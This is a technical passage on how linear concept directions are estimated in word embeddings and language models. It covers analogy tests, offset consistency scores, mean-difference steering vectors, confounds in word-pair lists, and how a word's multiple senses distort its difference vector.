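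In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) asked how much the difference vector contributes to a correct answer. He compared the standard method with simpler ones on 14 categories of analogies, including gender. One simpler method ignores the first two words of the question and returns the nearest neighbour of the third, which for "scream" may well be "screaming". On his main set of vectors, the standard method had a mean accuracy of 0.60 and this baseline had 0.24, but the baseline reached 0.70 for plurals. Subtracting the difference vector instead of adding it still gave 0.45 for plurals. A high score on plurals may therefore show only that singular and plural nouns, such as "banana" and "bananas", have similar vectors.

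The standard method also depends on excluding the three words in the question as possible answers. When Linzen allowed them, the nearest word was the third word of the question in 93% of cases and the second word in another 5%. After the difference vector is added to "scream", the result is usually still closest to "scream".

He then reversed each question, asking, for example, "debugging is to debug as screaming is to what?" The reversed question uses the same difference vector with the opposite sign, so accuracy should stay the same if the test measures whether difference vectors agree. Accuracy fell by 0.11 on average, and for well-known capitals it fell from 0.90 to 0.53. The changes correlated with those of the nearest-neighbour baseline (0.72), so they depended largely on how crowded the space is around the right answer.

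Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, showed with a line of algebra where the trouble comes from. Take the question "France is to Paris as China is to what?" Write o₁ for the difference Paris − France, o₂ for Beijing − China, and use the names of the places for their vectors. The test adds o₁ to China. Apart from a factor for length, the similarity of the result to Beijing is

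(China + o₁)·Beijing = China·Beijing + o₁·o₂ + o₁·China

Only o₁·o₂ measures whether the two difference vectors point in the same direction. The term China·Beijing measures whether a country and its capital have similar vectors, and Fournier and colleagues found that terms of this kind were by far the largest in word2vec. The o₁·o₂ terms were usually small, though their averages were positive for all 40 relations in BATS. Allowing the words in the question as answers lowered word2vec's accuracy on grammatical inflections from 0.686 to 0.099.

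These failures discredit the analogy test, but the difference vectors may still share a direction. As the averaging example shows, a real shared direction can produce cosines of 0.2, which are too small for vector arithmetic to give the right word.

### Pairs that match and groups that differ

To measure agreement directly, Fournier and colleagues proposed two scores. They call a difference vector an offset. The offset concentration score (OCS) is the mean cosine between the difference vectors of different pairs for the same relation:

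OCS = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} oᵢ·oⱼ

Here N is the number of pairs, and each oᵢ is a difference vector scaled to length one. Parallel differences give a score of 1, and independent random ones give about 0.

Word pairs can have a positive score without any regular link between a word and its partner. Suppose the countries lie in one region of the space and the capitals in another, far away. Then every difference from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, including the one from France to Beijing. The score is therefore positive even if nothing in the geometry connects France with Paris in particular.

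The pairing consistency score (PCS) tests for that connection. Fournier and colleagues shuffle the capitals among the countries and compute the cosines between the resulting false differences. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between two true differences is higher than a randomly chosen cosine between two false ones, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means that the true pairs are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 1 means that every cosine from the true pairs is higher than every cosine from the shuffled ones.

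They applied both scores to word2vec and the 40 relations in BATS, with up to 50 pairs each. BATS sorts its relations into inflection (singular and plural, for example), derivation (a verb and a noun made from it), encyclopedic facts (countries and capitals, animals and their sounds) and lexicographic relations (synonyms and antonyms). For comparison, they also built artificial relations, either by shuffling the partners for good or by pairing words from two different relations of the same type:

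| | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCS, true pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| OCS, partners shuffled within a relation | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| OCS, words from two different relations | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| PCS, true pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

For encyclopedic relations, shuffling removed only about a seventh of the concentration, and words from mismatched relations lined up better than true pairs did. The PCS was 0.559, close to chance. These vectors have a direction from countries to capitals, but it does little to identify the right capital. Inflections did much better on both counts. The artificial relations all had a PCS of about 0.5, as expected, and pairs of completely random words had an OCS of 0.000.

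The pattern held for five other sets of vectors, with some exceptions. Vectors built with the help of a database of common knowledge had the best score for inflection, 0.924. The input token vectors of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, scored 0.651 for inflection, 0.732 for derivation and barely above chance for the two semantic types.

Park and colleagues' test on LLaMA-2 used random pairs of words as its baseline, which is the easiest of these comparisons to beat. A concept could pass simply because the words on its two sides form separate groups. Thing⇒colour, with pairs such as "ant" and "black", may be an example, since it passed even though the words in such a pair differ in more than one property. Some colours are also likely to recur among its 21 pairs. If "ant" and another word are both paired with "black", the two difference vectors share the vector for "black", and that alone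 could give a cosine of about 0.5. Shuffled pairs would be a stricter baseline for language models too.

Shuffling has no effect whatsoever on the mean difference. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, points out that the calculation is insensitive to how one pairs the vectors. The reason is that the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

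(1/n) Σᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ bᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ

Pairing "king" with "actress" and "actor" with "queen" gives the same mean difference as pairing them correctly. Careful pairing helps by balancing the two lists. If every monarch on the male side has a counterpart on the female side, royalty cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Correct pairs are also needed to check whether the individual differences are parallel, which the mean difference can't show.

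### The mean or the first principal component?

Some steering methods use principal component analysis instead of the mean to extract a direction from a set of differences. They take the first principal component, which is the direction along which the differences vary the most.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared these estimators on activations, the vectors inside a model's intermediate layers. Each of their pairs consists of the same question with two different answers, one that shows a certain behaviour and one that doesn't. Write h₊ and h₋ for the two activations. They look for the vector v that, when added to h₋, comes closest to h₊ on average, and they prove that it is the mean difference. Let d = h₊ − h₋, and let m be the average of d. Then

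E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − m‖² + ‖m − v‖²

where E stands for the average over pairs. Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = m.

The theorem holds for any set of vectors with finite averages, whether or not the vectors point the same way, so it is not evidence that a concept has a direction. A small squared error also does not guarantee that the model's answers change as intended, as Im and Li acknowledge for individual examples.

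The first principal component of the differences can fail to give the concept direction even when the pairs agree perfectly. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, so if all the differences are the same vector, nothing remains and the first component is undefined. In the earlier example with 11 noisy pairs, the subtraction removes u completely and leaves only noise, so the first component is unrelated to the concept. Without the subtraction, the first component of these 11 differences is exactly the direction of their mean. The usual version can work when the differences are parallel but vary a good deal in length, which the definition of a concept direction allows. Even then it gives only a line, and one still has to decide which direction along it is female.

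Im and Li tested the estimators by steering Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven behaviours, such as refusing requests and accepting correction. They chose the best steering strength for each method on separate questions, then measured how often the model picked the answer that showed the behaviour. The mean difference scored highest on all seven, with an average of 75%, against 53% for the first principal component of the differences and 57% for a classifier's direction. The gap was widest for self-awareness, at 80% against 32% and 36%. The classifier came closest on refusal and correction, where it reached 80% and 82% against 90% for the mean difference. These results favour the mean difference, but they cover only one model from 2023 and one question format.

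### One direction or several?

Pairs can also fail to be parallel in a systematic way, since each kind of pair may have its own direction for the same concept. In section 2, for example, the difference between "man" and "woman" worked for changing the sex of a nurse, but the difference between "buck" and "doe" did not.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, looked for shared directions in 46 vision encoders, models that turn an image into a vector. They studied ten changes, such as from two to three, clean to dirty and young to old, and divided the images for each change into groups they call regimes. For the change from two to three, the regimes were handwritten digits, raised fingers, drawn dots and rendered spheres. Like Park and colleagues, they require each change to have one direction but let its length vary.

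No two photographs differ only in the number of fingers, so the researchers matched images of two fingers with images of three to minimize the total distance between the paired images' vectors. They call these pairs approximate. Within each regime, they computed the cosine between each pair's difference vector and the mean of the other pairs' differences. They also computed the cosine between the differences in one regime and the mean difference from another.

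Agreement was better than for random pairs of images in 99.1% of 2,530 tests within a regime, but in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests across regimes. The figures for individual changes ranged from 18.3% (dry to wet) to 99.3% (dog to horse). Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that shape identifies a horse in both a photo and a sketch, while three fingers do not look like the digit 3.

For the change from two to three, an image classifier trained on labelled pictures had cosines of 0.45 to 0.59 within the four regimes. Across regimes, its cosines were indistinguishable from chance in 8 of 12 cases and no higher than 0.05 in the other four. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had cosines of 0.51 to 0.74 within regimes and 0.08 to 0.29 across them, all above chance. For all ten changes, models with better agreement within regimes generally had better agreement across them too. This is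 a correlation across existing models, and the researchers make no causal claim.

A cosine of 0.45 within a regime is about what the averaging example gives for a single pair against u, where the noise is twice as long as the shared part. The pass rate is therefore near-perfect even though the agreement is quite loose. The baseline is also easy to beat. Its random pairs of images are neither matched for similarity nor drawn from the two values of the concept, so two separate groups of images would be enough to beat it.

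Pooling all the pairs for a concept can hide separate directions among them. Suppose there are many noiseless pairs, half with differences along a vector u₁ and half along a perpendicular vector u₂. The mean difference lies halfway between the two, and every left-out pair has a cosine of about 0.71 with it. The concept would easily pass a leave-one-out test, although its pairs share no single direction. Pairwise cosines would reveal the problem, because about half would be 1 and the rest 0.

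### Does agreement among pairs predict steering?

If the differences for a behaviour point in many directions, adding their mean to a model's activations might work less well. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that steering works for some concepts and fails for others, and that reasonable changes to the prompt could stop it from working.

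Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the difference vectors. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes, again with Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each question, they appended an answer that matched the behaviour and one that didn't, recorded the layer 13 activation at each answer, and took the difference. They averaged these differences over 250 questions and added the result to the model's activations on 500 others. They measured the effect as the change in the log-odds of the matching answer.

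The average effect was positive, but the log-odds moved the wrong way for about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Behaviours whose difference vectors had higher cosine similarity to their mean showed larger effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, the difference vectors were widely scattered, and some were at right angles to the mean.

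For a second measure, Braun and colleagues projected the activations for matching and non-matching answers onto the steering direction and divided the distance between the two group averages by the spread within the groups. Steering was also more reliable when this ratio was higher. The ratio correlated with the agreement among differences, so it isn't independent evidence. Researchers can calculate both measures from the training pairs before steering anything. Braun and colleagues note that they tested only one model, one steering method and multiple-choice questions.

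Noise in the estimate is unlikely to explain the failures. Even if any two difference vectors had a cosine of only 0.2, the mean of 250 of them would have a cosine of 0.99 with the shared direction. Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors from different samples of 200 to 500 questions were almost identical, with cosines above 0.99, whereas those from 5 to 30 questions varied widely. They conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. Low agreement could also arise because the differences contain something irrelevant that changes sign between pairs. If the matching answer is "A" for half the questions and "B" for the rest, the difference between the letters lowers the agreement among pairs but cancels out of the mean. Low agreement is therefore a warning, but it doesn't by itself prove that the behaviour has no direction.

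The direction of a mean difference can depend heavily on the form of the prompt, even when it is almost perfectly stable from sample to sample. Braun and colleagues also computed steering vectors for the same questions with seven kinds of prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples. Cosines between the vectors for different prompts ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors steered about equally well on average.

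## What else changes between the two words of a pair?

The mean difference keeps every change that a concept's pairs have in common, including changes unrelated to the concept. "Actress" differs from "actor" in gender, but it also has the suffix "-ess" and is probably the rarer word. The effect of such a change depends mainly on how many of the pairs share it.

### Shared and pair-specific changes

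Write the difference vector of pair i as

dᵢ = u + c + eᵢ

Here u is the change in the target concept, which we take to be the same for every pair. The vector c is the average off-target change across pairs of this kind, and eᵢ is whatever is left over for pair i. The mean difference of n pairs is then

(1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ = u + c + (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ

If the leftovers are independent, the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the confound c doesn't shrink. A change that occurs in only some of the pairs contributes to both c and the leftovers. For example, if the suffix "-ess" adds a vector s and four pairs in ten have it, c contains 0.4s. The leftover contains 0.6s for the pairs with the suffix and −0.4s for the others.

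Suppose that u has length 1 and that c is perpendicular to it and half as long. With an unlimited number of pairs, the mean difference is u + c, and its cosine with u is

1/√(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89

which is an angle of about 27 degrees. The table adds the noise from section 3, where each eᵢ has length 2:

| Pairs | Mean difference against u, no confound | Mean difference against u, with confound | Left-out pair against the mean of the others, no confound | Left-out pair against the mean of the others, with confound |
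|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 11 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 63 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The confound makes the estimate worse but raises the leave-one-out score, because the left-out pair shares both u and c with the other pairs. Without noise, every left-out pair would have a cosine of 1 with the mean of the others, even though that mean would still be 27 degrees from u.

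If context embeddings vary equally in all directions, a cosine of 0.89 still means that the confound accounts for a fifth of the variance in λ(x)·(u + c), which is supposed to measure the concept.

### Confounds in published word lists

Park and colleagues' example pairs show several off-target changes. In the table, "plausible" means that the change is apparent from the words themselves or from general knowledge, but its effect on the direction has not been measured.

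| Concept | Example pair | What else changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| frequent⇒infrequent | bad, terrible | "terrible" is more intense | plausible |
| small⇒big | brief, long | "brief" is more formal and mostly describes time | plausible |
| male⇒female | actor, actress | suffix, probably frequency | plausible; "king" and "queen" have no suffix |
| noun⇒plural | album, albums | final "s" | plausible |
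| English⇒French | April, avril | capital letter | measured overlap with capitalisation |
| French⇒German | ami, Freund | capital letter | measured overlap with capitalisation |
| English⇒French | April, avril | frequency in the training text | 90% of the text is English; effect on the direction plausible |

The best evidence is for changes in capitalisation. Under the causal inner product, Park and colleagues' capitalisation direction overlapped noticeably with the directions for every language contrast except French⇒Spanish. They suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals, while English and German each have their own. Whether this is a confound depends on how a language direction is used. The overlap is useful for switching a model from French to German, since German nouns need capitals, but a French headline in capitals would mislead someone using the direction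 to detect German.

Word frequency is harder to keep out, because the softmax rule has no separate term for how common a word is. Let λ̄ be the average of the context embeddings over a large body of text. Then λ̄·dᵢ is the average log-odds of the second word against the first. Suppose this average is positive for the pair "father", "mother" and negative for the pair "actor", "actress". Then the two difference vectors can't both be positive multiples of one direction, so at least one of them must contain an off-target change.

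If the second word is rarer in every pair, the difference vectors can be parallel, but the list of pairs can't separate rarity from the concept. English⇒French is probably close to this case, since nearly every French word will be much rarer in LLaMA-2's training text than its English translation. Some of that rarity is part of the concept, since "avril" is rare mainly because French text is rare. Frequency is a confound only to the extent that the French words are rarer in French text than their translations are in English text. Register (how formal a word is) may also differ between dictionary translations.

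The frequent⇒infrequent direction in LLaMA-2 is computed from pairs like "bad" and "terrible", which differ in intensity as well as frequency. Its overlaps with other concepts, discussed in section 2, could therefore reflect intensity instead of frequency.

### One pair can illustrate several concepts

Even a pair without obvious flaws doesn't show which concept it is meant to illustrate. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* notes that "king" and "queen" could stand for male and female, for words beginning with k and with q, or for neighbouring cards in a deck. Adding the pair "man" and "woman" rules out the letters and the cards. Each new pair rules out the readings it doesn't fit, leaving only the changes common to all the pairs.

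Those common changes may still include more than one concept. In three of Park and colleagues' lists, "bad" is the first word of a pair. Its partner is "terrible" in the frequency list, "worse" in the comparative list and "worst" in the superlative list. All three partners express a greater degree of badness than "bad". If most pairs in the frequency list also went from a mild word to a strong one, the list could represent intensity just as well.

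The difference vectors determine only the sum u + c, so no calculation on them can identify which part is the target. Park and colleagues assume that a list of pairs specifies the concept completely. Taken strictly, this means that whatever change the pairs share is the concept, and there is no confound. The name "male⇒female" is then an interpretation, which can be wrong. The component c is a confound because the researcher intended to vary something else.

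Benchmarks for social bias have a similar problem when their designers don't state what they intend to measure. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four sets of test sentences for measuring stereotypes in language models: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. These benchmarks compare a model's behaviour on contrasting sentences. If the sentences differ in something besides the stereotype, the contrast is an invalid test of it, just as a confounded word pair is an invalid example of gender. The paper found that the benchmarks often lack a clear statement of what they measure, and that ambiguities and unstated assumptions affect how they turn stereotypes into test items. Without a clear statement of what a benchmark measures, it is hard to tell which of its contrasts are invalid.

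*Toward a Flexible Framework* uses contrasting prompts instead because words are ambiguous. Its method scales each difference between two activations to length one and adds up the results, so that a few long differences don't dominate. The derivation assumes that the scaled differences scatter around the concept direction, which in the notation above amounts to assuming c = 0. If the prompts share a confound, the differences will scatter around u + c, and adding more prompts will only give a more precise estimate of that wrong direction.

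### How much does the choice of words matter?

Researchers studying bias in word vectors have directly tested the effect of word choice. They define a contrast with "seed words" and measure whether other words, such as names of occupations, lie closer to one side or the other. Most of this research used word2vec and similar older models.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, examined the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares a word's cosine similarity to one set of seeds with its similarity to another. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the seeds were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results were highly significant under the test. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the seeds to produce this reversal, so the example shows that it can happen but not how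 often. The example also compared only two words, "door" and "curtain", which makes WEAT's effect size either 2 or −2, its most extreme possible values, however small the difference in cosines is.

Frequency can produce such a result even when the word is neutral. Let w be the vector for "door", and let x and y be the vectors for the two seeds. If "door" has the same association with both seeds, then w·x = w·y. But a cosine divides each product by the length of the seed's vector, and in word2vec that length depends on how common the word is, so the two cosines are equal only if the seeds are equally frequent. The measurement theorem in section 1 avoids this error because it uses the inner product with the difference vector, though a frequency component in that vector would still affect the measurement.

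Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that the choice of pair need not matter. They propose measuring a word's association by the inner product of its vector with the first principal component of the pairs' difference vectors. If all the pairs have roughly the same difference vector, replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" should have a negligible effect. The argument is sound, but the condition is strong, and the word2vec vectors in section 3 were far from meeting it.

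Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, found that the choice of word list can have large effects. They collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 widely cited papers and trained word2vec models on newspaper articles, Wikipedia and book reviews, randomly resampling each collection 20 times to check that the results were stable. In one experiment, they measured how close six published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words. The results were consistent across lists for reviews of romance novels but varied widely for reviews of history and biography. Depending on the list, a researcher could conclude that the two genres portray women similarly or quite differently.

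One of the six lists included "baker", "counselor", "nanny" and "socialite", so it also varied occupation and social class. This experiment compared the female words with the unpleasant words, with no male words to subtract. It therefore shows how much the lists differ, but the difference between matched female and male lists might vary less.

Another of Antoniak and Mimno's tests does use both sides. They subtracted one list's average vector from the other's, ranked the whole vocabulary by cosine with the result, and compared the two lists' average ranks to get a score from 0 to 1. A published pair of female and male lists, with words like "sister" and "brother", scored 0.91. Another published pair for the same contrast, with words like "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches", scored only 0.38.

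A high score doesn't show that the contrast is meaningful, though. Antoniak and Mimno also built lists automatically, each from a random word and its four nearest neighbours. A list of words for shops and restaurants paired with a list of words for sports scored 1.00 after rounding, and so did a list of words for distances paired with a list of words like "example" and "explanation". The two lists in each pair differ in many ways.

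Readers can also spot confounds in the published lists. A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", which guarantees some association with women even if the text doesn't link women to housework. A list of unpleasant words included "cancer", which may occur more often in text about some groups than others.

Re-pairing the same words can also change the result, but only for some methods. For a standard list of gender pairs, Antoniak and Mimno found one dominant principal component, which disappeared when they shuffled the pairs. For pairs about social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", the shuffled pairs produced a component that explained more variance than the one from the correct pairs. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to whether a direction represents the intended concept. The mean difference does not depend on how the words are paired, as section 3 showed.

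In *[Re] Badder Seeds*, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) rebuilt these experiments from the description because the original code was not public. They confirmed most of the findings, including the wide variation among female lists. Antoniak and Mimno had also found that the main component explains less variance when the two lists have similar average vectors, with a correlation of −0.67 for automatically built lists. The replication showed the same tendency in Wikipedia and newspaper text but little or none in the book reviews.

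The choice of words also mattered in BERT and ELMo, two models from 2018 that give a word a different vector each time it occurs. Sedoc and Ungar (2019), in *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification*, pooled the vectors for "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" and found that the first principal component separated adults from children. Subtracting within pairs would have avoided this. If age contributes a vector a for adults and −a for children, it cancels in both "woman" minus "man" and "girl" minus "boy", leaving u.

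Some word pairs still failed to capture the concept, however. In ELMo, the first two components of the vectors for "John" and "Mary" separated "man" from "woman", but the components for "male" and "female" did not, even though that pair names the concept most directly. Sedoc and Ungar explain that people rarely use "male" and "female" as plain words for humans, and instead use them for animals or to mark an exception, as in "the male model". They plotted only a few pairs and did not measure how well each pair separated the words.

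### Can a better list remove the confounds?

Using more kinds of pairs helps if each kind has a different confound. Suppose a list has four equally large groups of pairs, each with a confound of length 0.5, and the four confounds are perpendicular to one another. Their average has length 0.25, and with enough pairs in each group the cosine with u rises from 0.89 to 0.97. Adding more pairs of the same kind would not raise it above 0.89. For gender, one might combine pairs with a suffix, pairs like "king" and "queen", family words and pronouns. For plurals, one might add pairs like "man" and "men", so that the plural word does not always end in "s".

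Sedoc and Ungar recommend almost the opposite, splitting a mixed list into uniform sublists, because they work with principal components of pooled vectors. There, the difference between names and ordinary nouns can hide the gender difference, and a long list of names can outweigh a few pronouns. With the mean difference, one can follow both recommendations by computing it separately for each kind of pair, checking whether the results agree, and then averaging them with equal weight. It would also make sense to leave out a whole kind of pair at a time in the leave-one-out test, because a confound limited to that kind would then lower the score.

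Researchers who know of a confound in advance can balance it by including pairs in which it runs the other way. "Actress" is longer and rarer than "actor", while "widow" is shorter than "widower" and probably more common. Including both pairs helps offset length and rarity, but not the suffix "-ess". Balancing requires enough words to choose from, and Park and colleagues had only 11 gender pairs for LLaMA-2.

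If exact balance is impossible, regression can do some of the same work. Let xᵢ be the change in log frequency between the two words of pair i, and fit

dᵢ = u + xᵢ f + eᵢ

by least squares. The vector f is the effect of frequency, and u is the estimated difference for two equally common words. This works only if xᵢ varies from pair to pair. If every second word is rarer by the same factor, u and f can't be separated, however many pairs there are. Any confound that nobody has measured also stays in u.

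The remaining remedy is to measure the confound's direction on separate pairs and subtract it. If m is the mean difference and f̂ is the confound's direction, scaled to length one, the corrected vector is

m′ = m − (m·f̂) f̂

In the example with unlimited pairs, an exact f̂ removes c and raises the cosine with u from 0.89 to 1. If f̂ comes from 11 noisy pairs and has a cosine of 0.86 with the true confound, the corrected vector still has a cosine of about 0.97 with u.

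Subtraction can also do harm, because f̂ may contain some of the target. Suppose the mean difference was already clean and f̂ makes an angle of 60 degrees with u. The subtraction then lowers the cosine with u from 1 to 0.87, which is slightly worse than leaving the original confound in. This could easily happen with the suffix "-ess", since every pair that adds it also changes gender. A better estimate is the mean difference of the pairs with the suffix minus that of the pairs without it, so that gender cancels and only s remains. The result of a projection also depends on the inner product, so projecting with the ordinary inner product will generally remove something different from projecting with the causal one.

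Subtracting gender from word vectors can leave some of it behind. Ethayarajh and colleagues study word2vec and related models, assuming that the vectors reproduce the statistics of the training text exactly. They prove that subtracting a word's components along all the difference vectors in a list of word pairs makes the word neutral with respect to those pairs. The guarantee covers only the listed pairs, so a word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be closer to "policewoman" than to "policeman". They suggest that this may explain why Gonen and Goldberg (2019) could still group words by gender after such a correction.

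Subtracting a frequency direction measured on a few synonyms could leave some frequency information behind in the same way. Subtracting the components along every difference vector from a longer list of synonyms would remove more of it, but each noisy pair would also remove a dimension that may contain part of the target concept.

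## What do a word's other meanings do to its difference vector?

A model stores one unembedding vector for each token, however many meanings the token has. "Queen" can refer to a monarch, a bee, a chess piece or a playing card, and γ("queen") is the same vector for all of them. "King" has other meanings of its own. A pair can therefore match in suffix, frequency and register and still differ in meanings unrelated to gender.

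### A vector as a weighted sum of senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied this problem in older word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe. A sense is one meaning of a word. "Tie", for instance, can be a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Imagine that someone goes through the whole training text, replaces every "tie" with "tie1" or "tie2" depending on its sense, and trains a vector for each while keeping all other vectors fixed. The theorem says that the original vector is close to a weighted sum of the two new ones:

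v(tie) ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v(tie1) + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v(tie2)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times that each sense occurs, so the weights are the senses' shares of the word's use.

The proof uses a simple model of text in which each short window has a hidden topic vector c, drawn from a normal distribution, and each word w appears in the window with probability proportional to exp(c·v_w). In this model, a word's vector is the average of the vectors around it, multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every word. If 70% of the windows containing "tie" are about clothing and the rest are about sports, the average for "tie" is 0.7 times the clothing average plus 0.3 times the sports average. Multiplying by a matrix preserves such sums, which proves the theorem.

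To test this, Arora and colleagues created artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one new word throughout Wikipedia, and trained vectors for the new words. With 10 pairs, the cosine between the trained vector and the predicted one averaged 0.91 for GloVe and 0.90 for their own method. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, the averages were still 0.77 and 0.75. Two random vectors with 300 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.06.

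For real words, they built a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, a dictionary database. They then measured how closely a combination of these sense vectors could match the word's own vector. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76. This supports the idea that a word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors, but it doesn't test whether the weights match the senses' frequencies. Only the artificial words tested that, and their two "senses" were random words, whereas a real word's senses are often related.

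### Do unembedding vectors work the same way?

Concept directions use the unembedding vectors of language models, and there is much less evidence about those. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that when a vocabulary is far larger than the number of dimensions, the best unembedding vector for a token is a weighted sum of feature directions shared with other tokens. This is consistent with the vector being a sum of the word's senses, but they don't argue that the weights are frequencies. Their tests on language models also used the outputs of attention heads, not unembedding vectors.

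Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Kernelized Bayesian Softmax for Text Generation*, plotted the context vectors that BERT computes for "monitor" and found two clusters, one for the verb and one for the noun. They argue, but don't measure, that a word's single output vector will settle at the mean of such clusters and may be far from all of them. Their method gives each sense its own output vector, and they report better translation, language modelling and dialogue. But the method also replaces the inner product with a more flexible function, and they found that both changes contributed.

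The softmax rule suggests that the weights could be quite different from frequencies. Suppose "king" the ruler and "king" the card were separate tokens with vectors γ₁ and γ₂. A single token for both should be as likely as the two together, so its ideal score is

log(exp(λ·γ₁) + exp(λ·γ₂))

This isn't a linear function of λ, so no fixed vector can give the ideal score in every context. Let γ₁ = (4, 0) and γ₂ = (0, 4), and compare their average with their plain sum:

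| Context | λ | Ideal score | Score with the average, (2, 2) | Score with the sum, (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about a monarch | (1, 0) | 4.02 | 2 | 4 |
| about a card game | (0, 1) | 4.02 | 2 | 4 |
| could be either | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.69 | 2 | 4 |

In the two clear contexts, the sum is almost exactly right, while the average makes "king" about 7.5 times less likely than it should be, relative to any other word. The average does better only when the context leaves the meaning open. A model that mostly sees clear contexts might therefore learn weights close to one for every sense, even rare ones. None of these papers measures the weights in a real unembedding vector.

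### What the extra senses add to a pair

Let k and q be the vectors that "king" and "queen" would have if they only ever referred to rulers, and let k′ and q′ stand for all their other senses together. If the ruler sense has weight a in "king" and b in "queen", and the weights for each word add up to one, then

γ(queen) − γ(king) = b(q − k) + (b − a)k + (1 − b)q′ − (1 − a)k′

The first term is the gender difference we want, shortened by the factor b. The shortening doesn't matter, because the definition of a concept direction allows the length to vary. The second term arises when one word refers to rulers more often than the other. It points along the ruler vector, so it reflects monarchy rather than gender. The last two terms come from the words' other meanings, such as bees and cards.

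Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector changes each of the last three terms but not their total, so only the total affects the model's output. The total equals (1 − b)(q′ − k) − (1 − a)(k′ − k), which depends on the other senses only through their differences from the ruler sense.

As a numerical example, suppose q − k has length 1, k and the vectors for the other senses each have length 3, and all of these are perpendicular to one another unless stated otherwise in the table. The 3 to 1 ratio is invented, but q − k is shorter because a king is presumably more like a queen than like a chess piece.

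| a | b | Other senses | Cosine with q − k | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | unrelated | 0.90 | 25° |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | unrelated | 0.53 | 58° |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | unrelated | 0.48 | 61° |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | the same for both words | 0.64 | 50° |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | the same for both words | 1.00 | 0° |

Even a modest share of unrelated senses distorts the difference vector a lot, because different senses of a word can lie much further apart than "king" and "queen". If every sense had a weight of one, which the softmax example suggests is possible, the cosine would drop to 0.23 when unrelated senses are included. Senses that the two words share, such as the playing cards, largely cancel out if they have similar weights.

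Some ambiguity shortens the difference vector without changing its direction. "Actor" can mean a male actor or an actor of any gender. If half its uses are neutral and the neutral sense lies midway between male and female, γ("actor") is a quarter of the way from the male sense to γ("actress"), so the difference vector loses a quarter of its length.

Averaging over many pairs removes extra senses that vary from pair to pair, but senses that follow a pattern stay in the mean difference. English⇒French may have such a pattern, because many English nouns, like "house", are also verbs, while translations such as "maison" are only nouns. A list with many of these pairs would plausibly give a direction that also runs from verbs to nouns, though I know of no measurement of this. Theories of word analogies have yet to deal with the problem either. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*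 (2025), for example, lists words with several meanings, like "bank", among the things its model leaves out.

The steering experiments on LLaMA-2 can't reveal problems caused by a word's other meanings. Park and colleagues tested male⇒female on 15 contexts that should end in "king". Two of these are about lions and one is about a deck of cards. Adding a steering vector changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by its dot product with γ(queen) − γ(king), which is the same whether the context is about monarchs, lions or cards.

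### Tokens that are pieces of other words

Tokenization adds another kind of extra meaning. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens, so Park and colleagues leave it out. Other tokens are both whole words and parts of longer ones. The French words "bas" ("low") and "est" ("east", and also "is"), for example, also begin English words such as "basalt" and "estuary". Park and colleagues write that they can't fix this problem and that it adds a lot of noise to their results.

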